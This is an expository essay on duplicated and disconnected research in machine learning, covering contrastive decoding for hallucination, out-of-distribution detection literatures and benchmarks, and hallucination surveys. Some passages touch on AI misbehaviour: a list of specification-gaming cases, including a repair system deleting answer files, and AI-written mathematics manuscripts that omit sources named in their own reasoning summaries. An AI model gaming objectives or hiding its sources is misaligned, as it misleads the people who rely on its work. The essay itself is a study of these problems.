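Seven years later, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the rule to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They used it only when the model was unsure of the next word, which lowered the ROUGE score by 0.977 percent, compared with 3.13 percent when they used it for every word. The evidence that it reduced hallucination is mixed. For one model, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.155 to 0.167, and another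 fell from 0.221 to 0.193. They trusted the first because its developers had trained it on this dataset, but they had no human ratings. In one of their examples, a driver kills an off-duty police community support officer on a motorbike, and the summary written with the rule says that the crash "killed a couple".

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, applied the rule to general language models that answer from a document. Given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, the model LLaMA still gave the number of wins as two, partly because its training data were out of date. One of their tests replaced the correct answer in each document with a random name. The largest LLaMA model they tried gave the document's answer 9.6 percent of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7 percent with the rule. Because the document's answer was false, the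 rule made the model more faithful to the document but not more factual.

A translation system has no obvious way to run without a sentence to translate. In September 2023, Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi compared the real sentence with a random one in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*. They also subtracted probabilities instead of logarithms. With their setting of 0.7, "fork" would score $0.40 - 0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.05$, "spoon" 0.245 and "trident" about 0.01, so this version would not choose "trident". Across 57 language pairs, the share of very poor translations from one model fell from 7.3 to 2.4 percent. Translations between English and French or German got slightly worse.

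Two months later, in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared each image with a copy covered in random noise. In one example, a model given a picture of a black banana shifts toward "yellow" and "green" as the noise increases. They dealt with the trident problem by excluding any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. In *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025) did the same for audio, comparing each recording with a silent one of the same length.

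### Who borrowed and who repeated

The table sets out the main debts and gaps in the six reference lists.

| Paper | Task | Compared with | Credits | Does not cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, October 2015 | Dialogue | No message | Speech recognition | – |
| van der Poel and colleagues, October 2022 | Summarization | No article | The dialogue paper | – |
| Shi and colleagues, May 2023 | Answers and summaries from documents | No document | The dialogue paper, image generation | The 2022 summarization paper |
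| Sennrich and colleagues, September 2023 | Translation | A random sentence | Other work on translation and text generation | The dialogue, summarization and document papers |
| Leng and colleagues, November 2023 | Questions about images | A noisy image | Image and text generation | The dialogue paper |
| Hsu and colleagues, June 2025 | Questions about audio | Silence | The document paper | The image paper |

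Most of this was borrowing. Van der Poel and colleagues took the rule from the dialogue paper and cited it. Leng and colleagues did not cite the dialogue paper, but they credited an image-generation method that uses the same formula and a 2022 paper by Xiang Lisa Li and others that introduced the name "contrastive decoding" for comparing a large language model with a small one.

The translation paper is the clearest duplication, since it cites none of the three earlier papers that had used the rule on text. Sennrich and colleagues had their own route to the rule, as two of them had already detected translation errors by altering the source and checking whether the translation was still just as probable. They also cited work on cancelling out the language model that a translation system implicitly learns. In their conclusion, they suggested that the method might discourage over-generic replies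 in dialogue systems, which is what Li and colleagues had designed it for almost eight years before. The translation and summarization groups both worked in Zurich, at different universities, so distance does not explain the missing citation to the summarization paper.

Two other papers each repeated a smaller step. Shi and colleagues knew of the dialogue paper and applied its rule to hallucination, but van der Poel and colleagues had done so seven months earlier, on one of the same datasets. Hsu and colleagues proposed adding noise to the recording as future work, 19 months after Leng and colleagues had added it to images. By March 2026, *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) had tested the image method on audio and credited its source.

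### One method with four names

A search for "hallucination" could easily miss a dialogue paper with "diversity" in its title. Björnson (2019), in *Reproducible Research*, describes a similar problem in signal processing. An array of antennas can aim a wireless signal at one receiver, but some of the signal reaches other receivers as interference. A good compromise is to take the settings that best suit the intended receiver and multiply them by a matrix that reduces interference to the others.

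Björnson found that many authors had independently proposed this method over two decades, with slightly different motivations and without citing one another. The earliest paper he found is from 1995. The method has at least four names, and two of them, "transmit Wiener filter" and "virtual signal-to-interference-plus-noise beamforming", share no words.

He doesn't think careless reading explains this. By 2019, one database held thousands of papers on the topic, but researchers could search it only by keyword, not by assumption or equation. He says that researchers, including him, usually check the last few years of a few venues for their specific problem, then develop a new solution, which is easier to publish if it looks unique. His column doesn't list the papers, so readers have to take his word that they were independent. But these researchers all worked on the same topic, which suggests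 that people can miss earlier work in a large literature even within one subfield.

### Defences and old mistakes

Researchers who defend image networks against adversarial examples may have repeated earlier mistakes as well as earlier methods. Designers of spam filters had already made the mistake of responding only to attacks they had seen. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where filters could not read it. Designers added software that extracts text from images, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should invent and simulate new attacks on a system before releasing it.

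They also say that a surge of papers proposing defences, more than 150 in about two years, spread misconceptions about how to test security. A defence tested only against existing attacks can look strong until someone designs an attack for it. But one of the clearest cases of weak testing in their history is from security research itself: the 2013 study that used an attack suited to linear classifiers on a nonlinear malware detector. Knowing the older literature therefore did not guarantee that researchers would avoid the mistake. Showing that later designers repeated it because they had not read that literature would require matching each failed defence with an earlier, published failure of the same kind.

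### Repeated effort

The published papers don't show how many hours separate groups wasted. For contrastive decoding, the waste was probably small, because the formula takes a few lines to derive and most of the work went into experiments that each group would have needed to run on its own models anyway.

More of the duplicated effort may have gone into fixing the side effects. Li and colleagues penalized only the first words, van der Poel and colleagues applied the penalty only when the model was uncertain, and Leng and colleagues excluded improbable words. These fixes address closely related problems, but each was tested on a different task, so it is still unclear which works best.

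### Delay

Dates put an upper limit on how long a known remedy went unused. The rule took seven years to get from dialogue to summarization and almost eight to reach translation. Translation researchers were only beginning to describe hallucination in 2017, when Koehn and Knowles published their paper, so only about six of those eight years should count as delay. Chatbots that answer questions about images or audio were new when researchers applied the rule to them, so most of the apparent delay there is not real.

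When Rohrbach and colleagues diagnosed the invented fork in image captioning in 2018, they already had a second model that saw only the preceding words. They could have subtracted its score from the captioning model's, which would have applied the dialogue researchers' rule to images five years before Leng and colleagues did. It is unknown whether this would have removed many invented objects from those captions, and the uneven results in summarization are a reason for caution.

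### Measures that nobody could compare

Shi and colleagues and van der Poel and colleagues both summarized BBC articles, but they used different measures of factuality and expressed the strength of the rule on different scales. On the same scale, van der Poel and colleagues' two settings are $a = 0.15$ and $a = 1.9$, while Shi and colleagues used $a = 0.5$ for summaries.

The image and audio papers both use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a dog is present, and both report an *F1 score*. This score combines *precision*, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of actual positives that it finds. The scores are not directly comparable, because the positive answer is "yes" for images and "no" for audio.

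Leng and colleagues report precision and recall, from which one can calculate how often each model identified an absent object as present. The table covers one of their three photo collections, with absent objects chosen at random.

| Model | F1, ordinary decoding | F1, contrastive | Absent objects claimed, ordinary | Absent objects claimed, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.95 | 86.99 | 11.7% | 15.9% |
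| Qwen-VL | 79.01 | 85.33 | 9.7% | 12.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 80.56 | 84.16 | 25.0% | 19.2% |

F1 rose for all three models. Two of them hallucinated more objects, but their scores still rose because they also missed fewer real objects.

In the audio study, the harder questions were about absent sounds that often occur with those in the recording. For these, the rule raised the F1 score of one model, Qwen2-Audio, from 0.281 to 0.435, while its accuracy fell from 0.469 to 0.460. Guessing or always answering "no" would give an accuracy of 0.5. Always answering "no" would also give an F1 score of 0.67, higher than any the rule achieved on these questions.

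Comparing the results on the same basis shows a shift in "yes" answers that is not visible in the F1 scores. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL had answered "yes" too rarely, and the rule made them do so more often. InstructBLIP and Qwen2-Audio had answered "yes" too often, and the rule made them do so less on questions about randomly chosen objects. In all four cases, the share of "yes" answers moved closer to half, the correct share. The rule may therefore work on such tests partly by correcting a general preference for one answer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) goes further, arguing that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucination in models that handle images.

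Shared tests would have revealed these differences sooner. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) applies methods from text, image and audio research to audio models under a single protocol.

### What the separate groups gained

Separate work can also confirm a finding independently. Sennrich and colleagues started from translation errors, used a different formula and a different comparison, and still found that penalizing output that doesn't depend on the input reduced hallucinations. This is better evidence for the general idea than another test by people who had taken the rule from the dialogue paper. The evidence is still limited, because groups that tried something similar and failed may not have published.

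Some versions also solved problems specific to their own field. Translation systems sometimes answer in the wrong language, and comparing with a random sentence made this worse for one model, raising the number of unwanted English outputs from 260 to 375 out of 57,684. Sennrich and colleagues therefore added a second comparison, in which they gave the system the same sentence but told it to translate into the wrong language, and the number fell to 88. A summarization researcher would have had little reason to think of this. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) cites later versions for medical images and for agents in three-dimensional spaces.

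Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that connecting the whole AI safety and AI ethics communities, or their worldviews, may not be desirable, because a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry. They recommend connecting particular research problems instead, and say that both fields miss opportunities when they study the same problem in isolation.

Their worry applies more to disagreements about values and priorities than to a decoding rule. Translation researchers who had read and cited the dialogue paper could still have chosen a random sentence as their comparison and added a second comparison for the wrong language, but their result would then have been less independent confirmation.

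## How separate literatures were joined

A food classifier given a selfie should reject it rather than label it as a food. Researchers have studied how to detect such unfamiliar inputs under at least five names: anomaly detection, novelty detection, outlier detection, open-set recognition and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detection. Work on anomalies goes back to at least 1969, while the name "OOD detection" dates from 2017. Since 2021, researchers have tried to connect these literatures through surveys and a shared benchmark, and later papers give an unusually full record of what changed.

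### Five names and four questions

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued that the five topics share their goals but had developed in isolation. They distinguished the topics by asking four questions. The first is what kind of change the system should detect. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but belong to the same classes, such as a scratched product on an assembly line. In semantic shift, a new class appears, such as a photograph of a cat given to a hot-dog detector. The other questions are whether the known inputs form one class or several, whether the system must also classify them, and whether it receives all the data at once or trains on some and receives the rest later.

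| Name | Change to detect | Known inputs | Also classifies them? | Sees all data at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Appearance | Treated as one group | No | No |
| Novelty detection, or semantic anomaly detection | New class | One class or several | No | No |
| Open-set recognition | New class | Several classes | Yes | No |
| OOD detection | Usually a new class | Usually several classes | Usually | No |
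| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the data | No | Yes |

Under this scheme, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection are practically the same problem under two names. They differ mostly in researchers' habits. Open-set researchers typically train on some classes of a dataset, such as six of the ten handwritten digits, and use the others as unknowns. OOD researchers train on a whole dataset and take their unknowns from elsewhere. They may also use extra training data, which open-set researchers avoid because it would undermine their theoretical guarantees.

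Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues made the same complaint, also in October 2021, in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They also give a good candidate for a rediscovery, the practice of training a system on outliers from other datasets to prepare it for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have called this "outlier exposure" and "background modeling", and it closely resembles a method from semi-supervised anomaly detection. According to Salehi and colleagues, each field considered the idea new, but the survey does not show who had read whom.

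Yixuan Li co-wrote both surveys, so they were not independent discoveries of the same gap. Li also co-wrote both versions of the benchmark described below and the 2024 sequel to the first survey.

The surveys also disagree on some terms. For Yang and colleagues, anomaly detection starts from a clear idea of what is normal, and outlier detection means cleaning a contaminated dataset. Salehi and colleagues say that the training data in anomaly detection may contain unlabeled anomalies, which makes it much more like what Yang and colleagues call outlier detection.

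*Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022), a later survey, uses another set of definitions, taken from a 2021 review by Ruff and colleagues. It illustrates them with horses. A zebra is an anomaly, a Falabella (a very small breed) is an outlier, and a horse of a new breed is a novelty. In Yang and colleagues' scheme, the zebra would be a novelty to a system trained only on horses, and an outlier if it turned up in an unsorted pile of horse photographs. The unifying surveys therefore made the relations between the fields easier to see but did not settle what the words mean.

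### What a shared benchmark found

A benchmark can test whether methods work outside the literature they came from. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested 35 methods on nine benchmarks, one from anomaly detection and four each from open-set recognition and OOD detection. The methods came from these three literatures and from research on model uncertainty and data augmentation (altering the training images). The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

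The table shows some of the results. The last two columns are for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. "Near" images are similar photographs of other kinds of objects, and "far" images include digits, textures and landscapes.

| Method | Origin | Open-set benchmarks (average) | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Open-set recognition | 80.6% | 73.1% | 63.1% |
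| MSP | OOD detection | 83.9% | 80.1% | 77.6% |
| KNN | OOD detection | 85.5% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| DRÆM | Anomaly detection | 67.2% | 72.7% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | Model uncertainty | 86.1% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| PixMix | Data augmentation | 84.1% | 79.6% | 85.5% |

OpenMax was an early deep learning method for open-set recognition, but on that field's own benchmarks it did worse than MSP, which uses only the probability the classifier gives its top answer. DRÆM comes from research on detecting defects such as scratches. It was among the best at detecting images that differ from the training images in texture and style, but poor at detecting new classes that look much like the known ones.

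The results also support treating open-set recognition and near-OOD detection as one task. Across the 13 methods that work on an already trained classifier, the average open-set score correlates at 0.86 with the average score on near images, but only at 0.45 with that on far images. Under measurement theory, this is roughly the pattern to expect if the two names refer to one task. The evidence is modest because there are only 13 methods and Yang and colleagues ran each of them once.

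The study tested anomaly detection in only one direction, because methods from open-set recognition and OOD detection could not run on the factory benchmark, which has no class labels. It therefore doesn't show whether those methods would help an inspector.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that data augmentation was the most effective approach, but their figures only partly support this. On three datasets, PixMix, a data augmentation method, averaged 88.8 percent on near images and 93.5 percent on far ones, while KNN averaged 89.0 and 90.6 percent. PixMix was therefore clearly ahead only on far images, and they did not run it on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

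Results for outlier exposure, which several fields had considered new, show how much can depend on the setup of a shared test. In the 2022 study, it scored 76.4 percent on near images for CIFAR-10 and 63.7 percent for CIFAR-100, well below MSP, and Yang and colleagues wrote that extra data seemed unnecessary. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) retested it in *OpenOOD v1.5* with a different set of training outliers, and it scored 94.8 and 88.3 percent, the highest near-image scores in their main comparison.

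Zhang and colleagues disclosed that the training outliers in the earlier version shared classes with the test outliers. This should have made the task easier, so the low scores in 2022 probably came from a lack of tuning, which Yang and colleagues had mentioned. The newer scores may be inflated too, because the training outliers still resembled one of the test sets. On far images, several methods that used no training outliers scored higher.

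The revised benchmark also tested whether detectors can distinguish a new class from a new appearance of a known class. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes, which a good detector should accept. Most detectors' near-image scores on ImageNet then fell by more than 10 percentage points, and MSP's fell from 76.0 to 60.8 percent. The detectors had evidently been reacting to unusual appearance as well as to new classes. This failure was hard to see while the two kinds of shift had separate benchmarks.

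### The map redrawn

By 2024, many researchers had switched from training a new classifier for each task to using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) counted the papers at leading venues that applied such models to the five problems. By June 2024, there were 13 on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection, two on novelty or semantic anomaly detection, one on outlier detection and none on open-set recognition.

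They conclude that OOD detection has absorbed open-set recognition. The better evidence is that OOD researchers had started to divide a single dataset into known and unknown classes, as open-set researchers used to do. The count of zero could also mean that authors chose the more popular name for the same work.

It is unclear how much the 2021 survey contributed to the merger. Its authors also wrote much of the follow-up work, and Miyai and colleagues give technical reasons for the changes. Novelty detection with one known class had become less interesting because scores on the usual tests had reached about 99 percent. CLIP also reduced the need for large unlabeled collections, which removed much of the demand for outlier detection. CLIP may have contributed as much to the merger as the survey did.

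### A survey of hallucination

The 2022 *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* joined separate literatures by collecting work on one symptom, so a reader who knew only one name for it could find the others. The survey treats "faithfulness" as the opposite of "hallucination", so it covers papers on faithful output even if they never mention hallucination. It also connects repetitive translations, which Raunak and colleagues call oscillatory hallucinations, with earlier papers on "over-translation".

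The survey lists measures and remedies by task, which helps readers look for methods to transfer between tasks. For example, it suggests that translation researchers try constrained decoding, which restricts what a system may write, because dialogue researchers had used it against hallucination. It also describes research on hallucination in vision-language systems as still at a very early stage, although Rohrbach and colleagues had published their captioning study four years earlier. According to the survey, these systems were likely to hallucinate for "similar reasons" to text systems, because developers build many of them from language models. The survey offers no experiment to test this claim of a shared cause.

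A synthesis can also pass on errors. The survey's formula for CHAIR takes the number of objects a caption names that are absent from the image and divides it by the number of objects in the reference, whereas Rohrbach and colleagues divided by the number of objects the caption names. If a caption names five objects, one of them absent, and the reference contains ten, the original score is 0.2 and the survey's formula gives 0.1. The survey also says that early work comparing neural with statistical translation did not explicitly use the term "hallucination", although Koehn and Knowles used the phrase "hallucinated content".

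Later papers suggest that the word "hallucination" spread faster than agreement about its meaning. Maleki and colleagues found no standard definition in papers published up to October 2023. Remedies also do not always spread between fields that share the term. Sennrich and colleagues published their translation remedy in 2023 without citing closely related methods from dialogue and summarization.

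### A list of examples

Krakovna's public list of specification gaming, begun in 2018, is less demanding to read than a survey. An entry needs only an objective, a behavior and some reason to think that the behavior was not what the designers wanted. The list could therefore group robots, video games, evolved creatures and GenProg's deleted answer files without a theory of what they had in common. Such stories are easy to remember and retell, and researchers can cite the list.

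Some evidence suggests that the list had an effect. Mittal and colleagues' 2026 search found the term "specification gaming" established enough to keep, though "reward hacking" remained the main name. The list drew AI safety researchers' attention to program repair more than it drew repair researchers' attention to reward hacking, since recent repair papers by Cai and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues show little sign of using work on reward hacking.

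A list of surprising cases leaves out the ordinary ones, so it cannot show how common a failure is. Its entries share a symptom, but a reader who wants to fix one of the failures still has to work out its cause.

### One system, several communities

When a single model handles text, images and speech, researchers from different subfields can end up studying the same model. They no longer have to ask whether a captioning network and a translation network fail alike, because the same parameters produce both outputs. Even so, the outputs may fail for different reasons, such as a weak image component for captions and outdated training text for translations.

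The clearest case in the OOD literature is *unsolvable problem detection*. Miyai and colleagues describe it as the form that OOD detection takes for models that answer questions about images, and they connect it with hallucination. Several of them had also developed the test for it, so they have a stake in this account. The test has three kinds of problem:

- The correct answer is missing from the options.
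- None of the options has anything to do with the question.
- The question does not fit the picture.

The model should decline to answer each unsolvable problem. For the main score, each of these problems is paired with a normal version, and the model gets credit only if it handles both correctly. A model that always answers or always declines therefore scores zero. This avoids a loophole in CHAIR, where a captioning model can improve its score by naming fewer objects.

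Two leading open models of the time, LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, almost never declined to answer unsolvable questions. GPT-4V did better but still fell well short. These models are now several generations old, so the method is of more interest than the scores. Different instructions helped different models, which suggests that the same failure may need different remedies even in closely related systems. Unsolvable questions also appear in MuirBench, a benchmark that tests models on several images at once.

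Anomaly detection has also moved toward shared systems, which can bring several research communities together before they have a common way to measure failures. One group applied GPT-4V to factory images, X-rays, three-dimensional scans, traffic scenes and time series, which had mostly needed separate systems. The group reported only examples, so there were no scores to compare across these fields. Another project, AnomalyGPT, counted an answer as right if its "yes" or "no" on whether an image contained an anomaly was correct, even if the explanation that followed was wrong.

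The shared type of system seems to have helped remedies as well as names spread to speech research, since researchers have now tested methods from text and image research on audio models.

### AI systems and uncited earlier work

AI systems can also look directly for matches between literatures, as in Mittal and colleagues' search. A search that starts from a description of a failure does not require knowing the failure's name. However, AI systems that can find earlier work do not always credit it.

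In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, covering 372 groups of related problems. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of these groups and found several constructions close to earlier work that the manuscripts did not cite. One manuscript, on fast-moving charged particles and the electromagnetic fields they create, tracks the change in a particle's momentum over a short interval. This idea is related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The published summary of the AI's reasoning cites them six times, but the manuscript never mentions them. Another manuscript, on *spin glasses*, a model of disordered magnets, omits two earlier papers that are named in its reasoning summary.

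Xie groups these cases under "rediscovery without citation". But if the system had the earlier work in view while developing the argument, it did not rediscover anything, and the manuscript simply fails to credit that work. The other cases are harder to classify. For example, a proof of a new bound on the speed of matrix multiplication follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, and Xie does not report that the reasoning summary names the paper. A language model may have learned a method from its training text without the source appearing in its reasoning, so a missing citation is even weaker evidence of independence for AI systems than for human authors.

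Xie's study can't show how common the problem is. The 38 groups are among the most prominent problems in the release. An AI system did the initial reading and comparison with earlier literature, and for some entries it relied partly on its existing knowledge instead of running a new search. The system could therefore have missed earlier work or overstated how close a match was.

The same manuscripts connect fields that had little contact. One uses a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to settle a famous question about Thompson's group $F$, an infinite group studied in algebra. Another applies a 2009 theorem about simple computer circuits to a problem in number theory. Xie found that manuscripts in the release repeatedly use established methods in new settings. AI systems may therefore be good at applying a remedy from one subfield to another, but readers may be unable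 to see where it came from. For work on failures in machine learning, the missing source could matter in practice because it might record when the remedy fails.

### The price of a winning term

Once researchers settle on one name, a single search finds work that used to be scattered, and newcomers have fewer terms to learn. But the name can also become too broad to identify a particular problem. Geirhos and colleagues risked this when they extended "shortcut learning" to reward hacking, and "out-of-distribution" has broadened further.

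Yang and colleagues write in their survey that "distribution" should usually refer to the classes, so a blurred picture of a dog is still a familiar input to a dog classifier. But for a game-playing agent or a cautious medical system, they let it refer to the inputs themselves, which would make the blurred picture unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work, so they proposed one. Roughly, data are out-of-distribution if nearly all of them fall where the training distribution has almost no probability. Taken literally, this definition would include heavily blurred dog pictures if the training set had none, but they count such pictures as familiar in their benchmark.

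The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has lost most of its literal meaning with CLIP. Users cannot easily tell what was in the model's enormous training set, which may well have contained many images of the supposedly unfamiliar objects. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an OOD image as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. They also found that "open-vocabulary" detection was coming to mean two different things. In anomaly detection, it means testing on classes absent from training, but in OOD detection the test also included the training classes. They proposed separate names for the two settings.

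The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) can also cover inputs that a model handles correctly. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that loses about 13 percent of its accuracy when the brightness of the images changes, but still gets more than 80 percent of them right. Whether these images count as OOD depends on an arbitrary threshold. The paper distinguishes inputs outside the training distribution from inputs outside the *model's scope*, which are those the particular model can't handle. An engineer who wants to prevent wrong answers cares mainly about scope, since rejecting every unusually bright picture would also discard many correct answers.

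The meaning of "hallucination" has widened in a similar way. The 2022 survey applies the term to a language model that reproduces someone's real email address from its training data, because the address does not appear in the input. The output is factual but unfaithful to the input. Fact-checking it would worsen the privacy problem by confirming that the address is real.

A broad name does less harm when authors also say which problem they mean. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps "OOD" (out of distribution) for any mismatch between training and use, but also requires a description of what changed, such as the starting situation, the observations, the effects of actions or the reward. A robot on an unexpectedly slippery floor and a robot with a tilted camera are both out of distribution, but the first has to relearn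 what its movements do, while the second may only need its camera straightened.
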